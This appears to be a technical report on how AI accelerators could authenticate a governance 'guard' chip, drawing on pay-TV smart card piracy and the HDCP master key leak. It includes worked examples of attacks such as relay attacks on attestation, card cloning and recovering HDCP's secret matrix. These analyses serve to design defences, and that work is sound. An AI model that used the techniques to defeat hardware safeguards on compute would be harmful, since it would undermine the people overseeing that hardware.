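Hopper leaves NVLink traffic between GPUs unencrypted. NVIDIA says that its successor, Blackwell, can encrypt NVLink and supports direct, protected transfers over PCIe. It says its Vera Rubin racks, announced in January 2026, extend protection to the CPUs, GPUs and NVLink connections of a whole rack. A guard would have to control these links in large training runs.

NVIDIA has not announced a matching change in which side checks which. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for defending AI labs against the most capable states. It notes that Blackwell still relies on the CPU's protected environment to isolate its memory and verify code, and that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. *SoK* (Wang, Huang and colleagues) reviewed 51 designs for securing accelerators and found that 42 relied on a CPU's protected environment.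 Most of the designs also lacked features essential for correct attestation.

NVIDIA might be able to add a check of the guard without new silicon. The firmware for the H100's control processor, which answers SPDM requests, comes with the driver and carries NVIDIA's signature. NVIDIA could perhaps release a version that requires a guard's certificate. The company would also have to prevent owners from loading older firmware and remove the option of working without encryption.

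### What an accelerator would need to judge a guard

An accelerator that authenticated its own guard would have to perform the checks that CPU software performs for an H100, using a root public key that the owner cannot change. NVIDIA's verification software uses its own copy of the root certificate and ignores the one the driver supplies, because a corrupted driver could supply a false root that matches false certificates. An accelerator could keep its copy in permanent memory. SPDM lets system builders and customers' IT staff load extra certificate chains into a device, so an accelerator must not accept a guard just because its certificates lead to a root the owner chose.

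The accelerator also needs reference measurements, a list of the firmware that a guard may run. The makers will update the guards, so a permanent list would soon be out of date. The accelerator could instead accept new lists with a valid signature and refuse to return to an older one, since older lists approve firmware with known flaws. It should also read the guard's reported operating mode. DMTF defines an "invasive debug mode", in which someone may be able to change a device's firmware or read its keys, and advises against trusting a device in this mode. A genuine guard in debug mode could still pass the certificate check.

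The accelerator also needs a good source of random numbers. An attacker who could predict the accelerator's next challenge could get the real guard to sign it in advance, remove the guard and replay the signature later. Hardware random number generators sometimes fail without warning. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) cites AMD Zen 5 processors in which certain instructions could return poor random values while reporting success.

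Current revocation data is the hardest requirement to meet. The software that checks an H100 can get this data from NVIDIA over the internet, but a guarded cluster may have no outside connection, as in the draft by Thiergart and colleagues. Someone would then have to bring in a signed list of revoked keys by hand. The signature shows who issued the list, but not whether a newer one exists. An owner with a clone could keep it working by never delivering a list that includes the clone's key.

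An accelerator can use version numbers to reject a list older than the one it has, but not to detect that a newer list was never delivered. Expiry dates would force the owner to deliver new lists if the accelerator has a clock the owner cannot set back. Without a clock, the accelerator could generate a new random number for someone to carry to the authority. The authority would sign that number together with its latest list. Because the signature covers the new number, the authority must have signed after the accelerator made its request. The accelerator could then do a fixed amount of work before requiring another signed list. At 32 bytes each, requests from 100,000 accelerators would total about 3 megabytes.

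This would let the authority stop an honest owner's accelerators by declining to answer. Revocation helps only after someone has discovered which key the attacker stole.

### What a successful exchange rules out

A successful exchange proves that something with access to an accepted key answered a fresh challenge. The table compares what happens if the accelerator checks nothing, checks certificates, or accepts only the guard whose public key it stores.

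| Device in the guard's place | Accelerator checks nothing | Accelerator checks certificates | Accelerator stores one guard's public key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device without credentials | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Clone | Passes | Passes until the makers revoke the copied key | Passes only at the original guard's accelerator |
| Counterfeit | Passes | Passes until the makers revoke its certificate or the provisioning key | Fails |
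| Emulator with a copied device key | Passes | Same as a clone | Same as a clone |
| Emulator with a forged identity | Passes | Same as a counterfeit | Fails |
| Relay | Passes | Passes | Passes only if it reaches the stored guard |

Asking for measurements wouldn't change most of these results, because anyone with a stolen signing key can sign false measurements too.

Firmware measurements can help against cloning if the guard derives its signing key from them and a permanent secret. The H100 does something similar, combining a secret fused into the chip with firmware measurements to produce its attestation key. If an attacker copied only the derived key from such a guard, the clone would stop working once the makers changed the firmware and accelerators rejected the old version. To make a clone that kept working, the attacker would need the permanent secret.

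SPDM cannot guarantee that each identity belongs to only one device. DMTF strongly recommends a unique key for every device, but the standard doesn't cover how keys are created and installed. A guard that shares its key with others in its batch could therefore still follow the protocol correctly.

### The relay, from TPMs to encrypted connections

A relay passes the certificate check without a copied or forged identity. In Parno's 2008 cuckoo attack, a user wants to know whether a computer is free of malware before typing a password into it. The infected computer relays the check to a genuine TPM in a second machine with clean software. The TPM's signed statement is accurate, but it describes the second machine. The user accepts it and types the password into the infected computer.

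The random number proves that the statement is new, but nothing proves that the statement came from the computer in front of the user. Confidential computing, where customers check distant machines over the internet, has the same gap. In 2025, for example, the TEE.fail attack used an attestation report borrowed from a genuine NVIDIA GPU.

The usual defence is to bind the attestation to the connection, by including some value from the connection in the signed statement. This is among the security goals in IETF's *SEAT Use Cases* (2026), a draft from the main standards body for internet protocols. The difficulty is in choosing the value. Sardar and colleagues examined designs for TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, in which the server sends its attestation during the handshake, the opening exchange that sets up the connection. They tested seven choices:

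1. the random number that the client sends as part of TLS
2. a separate random number that the client sends for the attestation
3. a value computed at the start of the handshake, before the two sides have agreed on a secret
4. the server's public key
5. the attestation random number and the early value together
6. the attestation random number and the server's public key together
7. the attestation random number, the early value and the server's public key together

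All seven choices allowed a relay when modelled in ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol or proves that none exists within the model.

In these attacks, the attacker obtains a temporary private key that software on the genuine server created for its TLS connections. The better-protected attestation key stays on the server. The attacker's machine uses the temporary key to complete the connection while the genuine server supplies the attestation, so the client trusts the wrong machine. This requires more than Parno's attack, which needed no stolen key, but much less than cloning the server's attestation identity.

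An attacker can see or compute all the values in the list, so a signed statement that contains them doesn't show who holds the finished connection's secret. Sardar and colleagues argue that the attestation must depend on a secret the two ends share. They recommend requesting the attestation after the handshake, when such a secret exists.

Sardar and colleagues first reported the problem to a vendor in October 2025, and in March 2026 it received a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. The affected software included products from Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems and Privasys, as well as a design by Meta. By September 2026 Privasys had switched to attestation after the handshake, and an industry consortium had archived its own vulnerable code. The researchers still considered the Edgeless Systems and Meta implementations vulnerable. They count 14 published security notices, but this overstates the number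 of relay flaws because some notices describe the same flaw and others concern flaws of a different kind.

The analysis covers only TLS connections where only the server authenticates itself, so it does not settle whether SPDM is vulnerable. SPDM's main mode seems stronger on this point. The responder signs the key exchange directly with a key from its certificate chain. The requester can also ask for a summary of the responder's measurements in the same signed message, so that one signature covers the device, its software and the session. An attacker who learned the responder's temporary secret *b* could still compute that session's key, but a device that follows the standard's advice uses a new *b* each time.

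The gap could return if an accelerator authenticated the guard in one connection and asked for measurements in another. A relay could direct the two connections to different devices, so the accelerator would have to confirm that both signatures came from the same guard. DMTF describes a similar risk in the pre-shared-key mode, where nothing links the device that signed an earlier statement to the device that holds the shared secret. It advises against starting a pre-shared-key session after receiving a signed statement unless some other mechanism links the two devices.

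If the accelerator avoids these mistakes, a relay never obtains the link keys, and the owner can only use tricks such as showing the distant guard an idle accelerator.

### Wires, deadlines and pairing

One way to stop relays is to connect the guard to the accelerator with dedicated wires inside the secure enclosure, and have the accelerator accept keys only over those wires. Parno considered something similar for TPMs, a dedicated port that would let a user reach the chip directly. SPDM can't enforce this by itself because it works over many kinds of connection. For example, DMTF's reference implementation, *libspdm*, supports the internet protocol TCP. The accelerator's designers would have to restrict the connection in hardware, and the restriction would work only as long as the enclosure kept the owner away from the wires.

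Some H100 systems include a separate security chip that checks the GPU's firmware as the GPU starts. The GPU's own permanent boot code checks the same firmware again, so an attacker who replaced the security chip would still have to pass the second check. An accelerator could not repeat a guard's work like this, because it would have to assess its own workload.

Another possible defence is to limit how long the guard can take to answer. SPDM has deadlines, but they are meant to tell a requester when to resend a message. A responder gets 100 milliseconds for replies that need no cryptography. A signal in optical fibre travels about 20,000 kilometres in that time, enough for a round trip between London and Los Angeles. For signatures, the responder announces its own time limit and can request more time.

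A time limit that could detect a guard in the next rack would have to be about a million times shorter. Ten metres of cable adds roughly 100 nanoseconds to a round trip, and the time a chip takes to produce a signature can easily vary by more than that. Distance-bounding protocols avoid this problem by leaving the signature out of the timed exchange. The guard prepares a secret pattern, answers a rapid series of one-bit questions using very simple circuits, and signs a record of the answers afterwards. A relay too far from the genuine guard would have to guess each answer, and with an even chance on each bit, it would get 32 in a row right about once in four billion attempts.

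Both chips would need special circuits for this, and neither the flexHEG reports nor SPDM includes them. The owner could also move the genuine guard close enough to meet the limit. Clones and counterfeits would pass too, since they can sit where the genuine guard should be.

Pairing looks more useful against relays because it doesn't depend on distance. If an accelerator accepts only one guard, a relay has to reach that guard, so the owner cannot use one guard for a whole room of accelerators. If the guard also accepts only that accelerator, the owner cannot connect it to an idle one instead, and the relay does little more than lengthen the connection between the paired devices.

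Pairing complicates repairs, however, because an accelerator whose guard fails is useless until someone authorizes a replacement. Makers of game consoles and cinema projectors have had to solve the same problem. If a signed message can authorize the new pairing, anyone who steals the signing key can pair an accelerator with a false guard, so that key needs as much protection as a provisioning key.

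## Pay-television smart cards, clones that released the decryption keys

Satellite broadcasters have used something close to the lighter flexHEG design since the 1990s. Any home in range can pick up the encrypted signal, and the viewer's receiver has the hardware to decrypt it but not the key. A smart card, a plastic card with a small processor inside, checks whether the viewer has paid for the channel and, if so, gives the receiver the key, called a control word. The control word corresponds to an accelerator's session key and the card to its guard processor. The viewer has both the receiver and the card at home and can put anything in the card slot.

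### Entitlements and control words

A control word typically lasts 5 to 10 seconds (Roelse, 2013, *A New Key Establishment Protocol and its Application in Pay-TV Systems*). Two kinds of message travel with the encrypted picture. An entitlement management message carries the cardholder's viewing rights, and an entitlement control message carries the encrypted control word. The receiver forwards both to the card. If the card has the right entitlement, it decrypts the control word and returns it to the receiver.

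If a broadcaster encrypted each control word separately for 10 million cards, sending each card a new 16-byte message every 10 seconds would take 128 megabits a second per channel, far more than the picture. Broadcasters therefore protect control words with a key that all authorized cards share. Anyone who extracts that key from one card can decrypt control words without a subscription until the broadcaster changes it. Satellite receivers may also have no way to send data back, so the broadcaster may never receive any data from a false card.

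### DirecTV's altered cards

DirecTV, an American satellite broadcaster, shipped its "H" cards with receivers from late 1996 to early 1999. Pirates learned to reprogram them to unlock every channel, including pay-per-view, so these false guards were genuine cards running altered software. According to The Register's *DirecTV attacks hacked smart cards* (2001), much of the research took place in Canada, where DirecTV had no licence and selling altered cards was not a crime. The U.S. Department of Justice put the black-market price at $325 to $425 a card. In an undercover operation that ended in June 1999, American agents sold 3,195 illegal cards to dealers and 382 to individuals, and DirecTV disabled them remotely the next month.

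DirecTV could reprogram both cards and receivers by satellite. It first broadcast a program that searched cards for altered software and damaged it, and pirates then made their cards refuse updates. DirecTV next sent the cards a few bytes of data at a time and reprogrammed the receivers to reject any card without them, so pirates had to load the data themselves. After 63 updates the pieces formed a program that could disable altered cards permanently, and DirecTV triggered it on January 21, 2001. The Register reported thousands of destroyed cards, and the Los Angeles Business Journal reported hundreds of thousands. DirecTV called the operation "by far our most successful effort", according to Next TV's *DirecTV Drops Bomb Before the Big Game*.

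This was possible because the receivers rejected outdated cards. DirecTV also had an advantage that accelerator makers would not have. A pirate has to keep receiving the broadcast he is stealing, so he cannot cut himself off from the updates as an accelerator's owner can.

The success did not last. Pirates who used a PC to emulate a card were reportedly unaffected, presumably because they could reload any software that DirecTV damaged. Next TV's *Black Sunday Fix Is in for DBS Pirates* reported that dozens of websites were soon selling workarounds, and altered versions of DirecTV's next card were already on sale. In 2002 the company began mailing out its fourth generation of cards in eight years, planning to distribute more than 15 million within six months. Next TV's *Pirate-Hit DirecTV Swaps Cards Again* puts the price of a card at under $10 and the cost of the whole exchange, including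 postage and customer support, at "several tens of millions of dollars". Each card was meant for a specific receiver, so households with several receivers had to match each card to the right one.

DirecTV also took legal action against buyers of card-programming equipment. According to EFF's *Satellite TV Giant Will No Longer Prosecute Users for Mere Possession*, the company sent over 170,000 demand letters and filed more than 24,000 federal lawsuits. EFF criticized it for making little effort to separate legal uses from illegal ones.

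### A million receivers with the card in software

EchoStar, DirecTV's main competitor, replaced more than 9 million cards in 2003, which it said cost $93 million, or about $10 a card. It blamed the piracy on NDS, a rival card maker. NDS engineers in Israel had reverse-engineered satellite-TV cards, but they testified that they had leaked nothing. Next TV's *EchoStar Wins Piracy Case* reported that a jury found against NDS on two counts in 2008 and awarded $1,500.

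The replacement cards were secure for four years at most. Viewtech sold "Viewsat" receivers, nominally for watching free channels. The *Amended Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California, 2011) found, on evidence that Viewtech did not contest, that every model an expert examined contained exact copies of code and data from EchoStar's cards. With additional software, the receiver could use these copied secrets to emulate a card, so it didn't need a real one.

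Viewtech sold at least 1,074,493 of these receivers between September 2005 and January 2009, and its founder estimated the total at 1.5 to 1.8 million. Viewtech also paid people to write new versions of the piracy software, which users downloaded more than 11 million times. That is several downloads per receiver, which suggests that owners came back for a new version whenever EchoStar deployed a countermeasure.

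Sales fell sharply in 2007, when EchoStar announced a new card technology called Nagra 3. Viewtech's founder then hired hackers to break it, and got 18 months in prison for the conspiracy. The court awarded EchoStar, by then renamed DISH Network, $214.9 million, the legal minimum of $200 for each receiver. DISH finished replacing its cards in the second quarter of 2009, and expected to have to replace them again.

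### Limiting how many cards to replace

*Attacks on Pay-TV*, a set of University of Cambridge lecture slides, describes a way to avoid replacing every card. The broadcaster creates 300 keys in 10 groups of 30 and gives each card one key from each group. It can then send a card new session keys encrypted with any of that card's ten keys. If pirates extract the keys from some cards, the broadcaster stops using those keys and has to replace a genuine card only if all ten of its keys were exposed.

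If pirates open 20 cards, the chance that they have found a particular card's key in one group is 1 − (29/30)^20, or about 49%. The chance that they have found all ten of that card's keys is 0.49^10, or about 0.08%. A broadcaster with 9 million cards would therefore have to replace roughly 7,500.

The scheme depends on each extraction staying expensive. By the same formula, 100 opened cards would force the broadcaster to replace about 71% of the rest. Pirates who can open one card can usually open others of the same design. The broadcaster also has to find out which cards they opened.

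### One genuine card for many receivers

In control-word sharing, pirates use one paid subscription to serve many viewers without breaking the card. They collect the control words (decryption keys) that the genuine card releases and send them to other receivers over the internet. Rambus' *Protecting Pay TV with CryptoFirewall Security Cores* (2015) dates the idea to around 1990 and attributes it to the open interface between card and receiver. Farncombe, a consultancy, argued that always-on home internet made the problem worse.

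Sharing control words takes very little bandwidth. An 8-byte control word every 5 seconds is about 13 bits a second, so a server could supply 10,000 viewers of one channel with about 130 kilobits a second, plus network overhead. The picture takes millions of bits a second, but viewers get it from the broadcaster's satellite.

The card is working correctly, with a valid subscription and keys that have not leaked, so a more secure card would not help. Francis, Sirett and colleagues (2005) proposed in *Countermeasures for Attacks on Satellite TV Cards using Open Receivers* that the card enforce rules on how receivers use it. Such rules might expose a card that answers requests for many channels at once. They would be less useful against a pirate who publishes the control words for a single channel, because the card then handles no more requests than it would for one household.

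Court action did not quickly stop control-word sharing either. The same California court's *Dish Network L.L.C. et al v. Dillion et al* (2012) concerned a website that had over 40,000 members and offered 120 piracy files. It describes both emulated cards and control-word sharing. DISH got the site's two domains taken offline on January 27, 2012, but two days later an almost identical site was running at a new address.

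The card sent the control word (the decryption key) to the receiver unencrypted, so a pirate could learn it, unlike an attacker relaying messages between two SPDM chips.

### Control words encrypted for one chip

The industry responded by encrypting the control word again, so that only one receiver's decryption chip could use it. *K-LAD Functional Specification* (2010), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, describes a "key ladder" that works this way and was already in use. Each chip has a unique secret of at least 16 bytes, which the maker stores in encrypted form in memory that nobody can rewrite. The ladder has four steps, written here with E_K(Y) for Y encrypted with key K.

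1. The chip derives a root key, K3, from its secret. An identifier for the broadcaster or its security supplier goes into the calculation, so each gets different keys.
2. The chip receives E_K3(K2) and decrypts it to get K2.
3. The chip receives E_K2(K1) and decrypts it to get K1.
4. The chip receives E_K1(CW), decrypts it to get the control word CW, and uses CW to unscramble the channel without sending it outside the chip.

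Only the last message has to change every few seconds, and the broadcaster can replace K1 and K2 without altering the chip. The chip can also prove it is genuine by using a key derived from K2 to compute its response to a random number. SCTE's *Open Media Security (OMS) Root Key Derivation Profiles and Test Vectors* (2018), an extension of the standard by American cable engineers, notes that the chip can use the same key to check messages from the other party.

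Someone who records the encrypted control word at one receiver can no longer use it in another, because the second chip has a different K1 and would decrypt it to a meaningless number. This amounts to pairing each message with one chip. Even a pirate who knows the control word itself can't load it into an ordinary receiver without first encrypting it with that receiver's K1.

The key ladder protects only chips that require it. Pirates can use receivers that accept unencrypted control words, which broadcasters try to prevent by controlling licences for the decryption algorithm. Pirates can also attack a subscriber's receiver chip instead of the card. Rambus, which has a commercial interest because it sells protected chip designs, reports that attackers have extracted both pairing keys and control words from receiver chips. One compromised chip can supply control words for everything its subscription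 covers. Roelse expects broadcasters to trace and revoke these chips. Pirates would also have to break into each ordinary receiver in which they wanted to use the control words, which makes the attack much less practical.

The most serious weakness is outside the receiver. In the older ladders, a trusted organization manages a secret that corresponds to a value built into the chips. Roelse points out that if this secret leaks, the only remedy is to replace every receiver.

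### A ladder without a central secret

Roelse, who works for the pay-television security company Irdeto, designed a ladder that avoids this. Each chip has its own key pair, and the trusted organization keeps only the public keys. The broadcaster creates a long-term key for the chip, encrypts it with the chip's public key, and signs the result. To deliver a control word, the broadcaster picks a random number *r* and sends it encrypted with the long-term key. The chip then computes the control word as *h*(*r*‖*PK*), where *h* is a hash function, *PK* is the broadcaster's public key, and ‖ joins the two end to end.

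The chip has no built-in list of approved broadcasters and accepts a public key from anyone. A pirate who knows a control word could therefore send the chip his own public key and a valid signature. But the chip would include his key in the hash, so he would have to find a value of *r* that still produced the broadcaster's control word, which is computationally infeasible. If the central organization and the broadcasters lose all their secrets, they can create new ones and keep using the same receivers. ETSI adopted the design in a 2017 standard.

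This protection would not carry over to accelerators. A receiver needs the one control word that the broadcaster chose, but two linked accelerators only need matching keys. A false guard could create its own signing key and send the same *r* to both. The accelerators would then compute the same session key and open the link.

ETSI's older key ladder would better resist a false guard, which could not get two accelerators to compute the same new key without knowing their secrets. The accelerators would still need fresh random numbers to stop replays. Receivers don't need them, because the broadcaster has moved on to another control word by the time a message is replayed. The makers would also have to protect a central store of secrets again. It would be safer to give each accelerator its own key pair, as Roelse does, together with a fixed public key for checking who sent the session key.

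### Receivers in homes and accelerators in data centers

Television receivers were cheap and sat in millions of homes. DirecTV could not tell which homes had altered cards, and inspectors could not have visited every one. A data center may have thousands of accelerators in one building, where inspectors could count them and check their enclosures. But pirates who sold cards to the public could not keep them secret, and DirecTV designed its countermeasures by studying cards that had been seized. A state that made counterfeit guard processors for its own use would have no reason to release a sample.

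A household would hardly spend $2,000 on opening a receiver chip to watch free television, but the owner of an accelerator that costs tens of thousands of dollars might accept the same expense. Having to repeat the work on every paired device may therefore deter accelerator owners much less than it deterred television pirates.

Replacing guards would also be harder than replacing cards. DirecTV's customers could change a card themselves, and those who didn't would lose their channels when the company switched off the old signal. A trusted technician would have to replace a guard inside a secure enclosure, and the accelerator's owner may not want it replaced. An accelerator with a false guard could keep running after a recall unless it stopped accepting the old guards after a set date.

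## HDCP, a link-encryption system whose master secret leaked

After a satellite receiver or Blu-ray player unscrambles a film, it sends the picture to the screen over a cable. High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) encrypts the signal on that cable so that nobody can record the film from it. A player sends protected video only to a device that can show it has a licence from Digital Content Protection LLC, a subsidiary of Intel.

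HDCP 1.x, the first generation, derived every device key from one master secret, which served as a provisioning key. In 2010 that secret appeared on a public website, and from then on anyone could make keys that licensed devices would accept.

### How one matrix produced every key

The master secret was a matrix *M*, a 40-by-40 table of numbers. Each device had a public vector *u*, a list of 40 zeros and ones that served as its identity, and a private vector *Mu*. When two devices with public vectors *u* and *v* connected, they exchanged those vectors. The first device then computed *v*·*Mu* and the second computed *u*·*Mv*, both modulo 2^56. If *M* is symmetric (its first row matches its first column, and so on), the two results are equal, and the devices can use that value as a shared secret.

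A smaller example works modulo 100. Let the rows of *M* be (12, 5, 7), (5, 30, 9) and (7, 9, 21), and let *u* = (1, 1, 0) and *v* = (0, 1, 1). Multiplying *M* by a vector of zeros and ones adds the columns of *M* where the vector has a 1. The first device's private vector is the sum of columns 1 and 2, (17, 35, 16), and the second device's is the sum of columns 2 and 3, (12, 39, 30). The first device adds the entries of its private vector where *v* has a 1, and gets 35 + 16 = 51. The second does the same with *u* and gets 12 + 39 = 51.

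Both are in effect adding the same four entries of *M*, where rows 1 and 2 cross columns 2 and 3, and get 5 + 7 + 30 + 9 = 51. An eavesdropper sees *u* and *v* but doesn't know the entries.

In real HDCP, every public vector had exactly 20 ones, and every private vector had 40 numbers of 56 bits each. The real matrix was apparently not symmetric. *The Master Key* (segher and Wanda, 2024) reproduces the instructions published with the matrix, in which a transmitter's key comes from rows and a receiver's key from columns. The two sides still agree because both add the entries where the chosen rows and columns cross.

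The scheme was attractive because it needs hardly anything except addition, and its designers wanted the whole system to fit in fewer than 10,000 logic gates.

### Recovering the matrix from ordinary devices

Suppose an attacker has extracted both private vectors in the example and then extracts a third, (24, 44, 37), from a device with public vector (1, 1, 1). Subtracting the second device's public vector from the third's gives (1, 0, 0), so subtracting their private vectors gives the first column of *M*, (12, 5, 7). Subtracting the first device's vectors from the third's gives the last column, (7, 9, 21). Subtracting both columns from (24, 44, 37) gives the middle one, (5, 30, 9).

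The attacker now has the whole matrix and can invent a device. For the new identity (1, 0, 1), the private vector is (19, 14, 28). When the invented device connects to the first genuine device, it computes 19 + 14 = 33, and the genuine device computes 17 + 16 = 33. The genuine device cannot detect that the licensing authority never issued the identity.

If the public vectors of the opened devices are the columns of a matrix *U* and their private vectors are the columns of *P*, then *P* = *MU*, and *M* = *PU*⁻¹ when *U* has an inverse. In 2001, Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues showed in *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* that this would work against HDCP, even though they did not know how the authority generated its keys. The attack does not depend on the method, because two devices can agree on a shared secret only if T(*v*)·*w* = T(*w*)·*v*, where T(*v*)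 is the private vector for *v*. If *v* is the sum of two public vectors, the right-hand side is the sum of their separate results, so the left-hand side must be too. T is therefore linear in every respect that affects a shared secret, so a matrix can represent it, and a different choice of keys would not have prevented the attack.

Arithmetic modulo 2^56 does not allow division by even numbers, and because every public vector has 20 ones, no combination of them can produce (1, 0, …, 0). The attacker may therefore recover a matrix that differs from *M*, but the differences never affect a valid identity. For each set size, Crosby and colleagues generated 10,000 random sets of public vectors and counted how often a set contained the 40 suitable vectors that an attacker needs.

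| Devices | Chance that their keys are enough |
|---|---|
| 40 | 29.5% |
| 42 | 77.3% |
| 44 | 94.0% |
| 46 | 98.2% |
| 50 | 99.9% |

Devices reveal their public vectors to anyone, so an attacker could find a suitable set of devices before opening any. The final calculation takes seconds. The attacker might not have to open any devices at all, because the authority's licence agreement let a manufacturer buy 10,000 key pairs for $16,000, or $1.60 each, and a purchase that large in effect included the master secret.

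Crosby and colleagues recommended replacing HDCP with standard cryptography, which they thought would fit in under 30,000 gates. About five years later, Edward Felten wrote in Princeton CITP's *HDCP Could Have Been Better* that the film industry still relied on HDCP and that their paper did not seem to have changed the industry's plans.

### The matrix becomes public

The matrix appeared online in September 2010. The press reported it on September 14, and Intel confirmed two days later that it was genuine, according to Silicon UK's *Intel Admits Theft Of Copy Protection Protocol*. The matrix's 1,600 numbers take up about 11 kilobytes.

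In the abstract of *The master key*, a 2024 talk at the German hacker conference 38C3, the speakers say that they derived the matrix themselves from public sources and "a bunch of cheapish hardware". If so, the matrix was neither stolen nor leaked, the attack came nine years after Crosby and colleagues predicted it, and the authority could not have prevented it by guarding its own copy better.

Felten explained in Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* that publishing the master key destroyed both of HDCP's protections. Anyone could now build an unlicensed device that passed as licensed, or record the opening exchange between two genuine devices, compute their private vectors and decrypt the video. Such eavesdropping is worse than anything a false guard could do alone, because it doesn't require replacing either device.

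An Intel spokesperson told reporters that using the matrix would require hardware rather than software, and that Intel would take legal action if an unauthorized device came to market (Dark Reading, *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak*). TechSpot quoted the company as saying that several hundred licensees would keep using HDCP.

In November 2011, Ruhr-Universität Bochum announced in *Checkmate! RUB researchers outsmart copy protection HDCP* that Tim Güneysu and a final-year student, Benno Lomb, had decrypted the video between a Blu-ray player and a television with about €200 of materials. They used a commercial board with a reprogrammable chip, which Tom's Hardware's *Intel HDCP Cracked Using $350 Hardware Kit* listed at $349, or $199 for academic buyers. Güneysu thought the method would hold little interest for pirates, who had simpler ones, but he saw a real threat to government and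 military systems.

A product that went on sale the next month used the matrix to add text, such as a feed of tweets, to encrypted video. bunniestudios' *Implementation of MITM Attack on HDCP-Secured Links* describes the device, a box that sits between a licensed player and a licensed screen. It replaces some of the encrypted pixels without decrypting the film, which its designer hoped would keep it within American copyright law. Unlike PCIe link encryption, HDCP has no check for altered data, because cheap video cables introduce so many harmless errors.

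HDCP stayed in use, as Felten had expected. He saw it less as a security system than as a way to control what electronics companies could sell, and big manufacturers still wanted licences and feared lawsuits. Makers of guard processors could rely on the same pressures against a company, but hardly against a state that had decided to break an agreement.

### Revoking identities that cost nothing to replace

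HDCP had a revocation list from the start, and a transmitter had to check that the other device's identity was not on it. This could work against a clone, but an attacker with the matrix can pick a new identity each time. An identity is a string of 40 binary digits with exactly 20 ones, so there are about 138 billion to choose from. The basic revocation list that HDCP 2 devices must be able to store has room for 944. Listing every possible identity would take nearly 700 gigabytes and would also revoke every honest device.

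The attacker can also compute the private vector of any genuine device whose identity he has seen. If he uses that identity, revoking it harms the genuine device's owner.

In an earlier note, Crosby listed possible repairs. The authority could revoke every identity that the stolen keys could be combined to produce, instead of just the stolen ones, but with 40 suitable keys that would mean revoking every identity. Another option was to issue no more than 39 identities for all the devices in the world.

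Crosby and colleagues also considered having the authority sign each public vector. Signing would stop an attacker from creating new identities, but he could still eavesdrop and could still clone any device by copying its signed vector and computing the matching private vector.

### Certificates in HDCP 2

Digital Content Protection LLC published a replacement, HDCP 2, in October 2008, two years before the matrix appeared. It shares little with the first version except its name and the format of its identities. The company's *HDCP Interface Independent Adaptation Specification* (2012) sets out the HDCP 2 exchange.

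1. The receiver sends a certificate with its identity and its public key. The transmitter checks the authority's signature on the certificate and looks for the identity on the revocation list.
2. The transmitter chooses a random 128-bit master key and encrypts it with the receiver's public key. The receiver decrypts it and returns a check value to prove that it could.
3. The transmitter sends another random number and must get the right answer within 7 milliseconds.
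4. The transmitter sends the session key, encrypted so that only the receiver can use it.

Each receiver's secret key is now independent of the others', so extracting the keys from 40 devices, or even 40,000, reveals nothing about the authority's key. The time limit restricts how far a relay can reach, although a signal in optical fibre could still travel to a device up to 700 kilometres away and back in 7 milliseconds.

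If a guard processor supplied session keys to an accelerator this way, the guard would be the transmitter, and HDCP 2 transmitters have no certificate. Their only long-term secret is a 128-bit constant that every HDCP 2 device shares. The accelerator would prove its identity to the guard, but the guard would prove almost nothing about its own, as in SPDM's default mode. HDCP 2's pairing feature only lets two devices store a master key so that they can reconnect faster, and either can still connect to other devices.

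Güneysu expected HDCP 1's weakness to remain a problem for years because newer devices had to work with older ones. HDCP 2 lets the sender block HDCP 1 devices from receiving some video, which protects that video but stops it from playing on older televisions. Accelerator makers would face the same choice between security and compatibility if a first generation of guards failed.

### What a stolen signing key would do

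HDCP 2 replaced the secret matrix with a secret signing key, and anyone who stole that key could also create unlimited identities. The signatures use RSA, a common public-key method. As a small example, suppose the authority's public key is the modulus 33 and the exponent 3, and its secret key is the exponent 7. To certify a device whose details are the number 5, the authority computes 5^7 mod 33 = 14. A transmitter cubes the signature, finds that 14^3 mod 33 = 5, and accepts the device.

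A thief who learns the exponent 7 can invent a device with the number 4 and sign it by computing 4^7 mod 33 = 16. The transmitter computes 16^3 mod 33 = 4 and accepts this device too. Real signatures use enormous numbers and sign a hash of the certificate, but a transmitter still can't distinguish a thief's signature from a legitimate one.

The two thefts differ in other ways, assuming that the attacker also has the constant shared by all HDCP 2 devices.

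| What the attacker can do | With the HDCP 1 matrix | With the HDCP 2 signing key |
|---|---|---|
| Create new identities without limit | Yes | Yes |
| Compute a genuine device's secret key | Yes | No |
| Decrypt a recording of two genuine devices | Yes | No |
| Issue false revocation lists | No | Yes |

The thief cannot compute genuine devices' keys, so lookup tables like those in the flexHEG proposal would still keep counterfeits out. The tables would be useless in HDCP 1, where the attacker could take over a listed identity.

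The authority signs certificates and revocation lists with the same key, so someone who stole that key could also forge revocation lists. A device replaces its stored list with any correctly signed list that has a higher version number, up to a maximum of 65,535. The thief could issue an empty list with that number, and a device that accepted it would never accept another. Signing revocation lists with a separate key would prevent this.

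HDCP 2 also has only one level of certificate. The authority's key signs every receiver's certificate directly, so if that key were stolen, every transmitter would need a new public key. The design is still current. W3C's *Encrypted Media Extensions HDCP Version Registry* (2025) lists version 2.3, from 2018, as the latest for HDMI, and in Intel's *F-Tile DisplayPort IP Design Example User Guide*, devices still check revocation lists with the authority's 3,072-bit key.

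### Keeping a provisioning key safe

The usual precaution for a provisioning key is to create it inside a hardware security module that never releases it, and to keep the module in a vault with no network connection. Someone who breaks into the factory's computers then can't copy the key.

An intruder who cannot copy a key may still be able to use it. DigiNotar, a Dutch company that certified websites, kept its signing keys in hardware security modules, but in 2011 an intruder got its systems to sign more than 500 false certificates. Somebody then used a false certificate for Google's sites to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 users, nearly all in Iran. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates, including those of honest customers such as parts of the Dutch government, and the company went bankrupt within weeks.

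Guards are easier to certify offline than websites, because a factory can wait for its certificates. A factory making a million guards a year would produce about 19,000 a week. Staff could carry each week's public keys to the vault and return with the certificates. The signing module could also count its signatures, and inspectors could compare the count with the number of guards that left the factory. But the factory's list could include a few keys that never came from a guard, and the module would sign those too.

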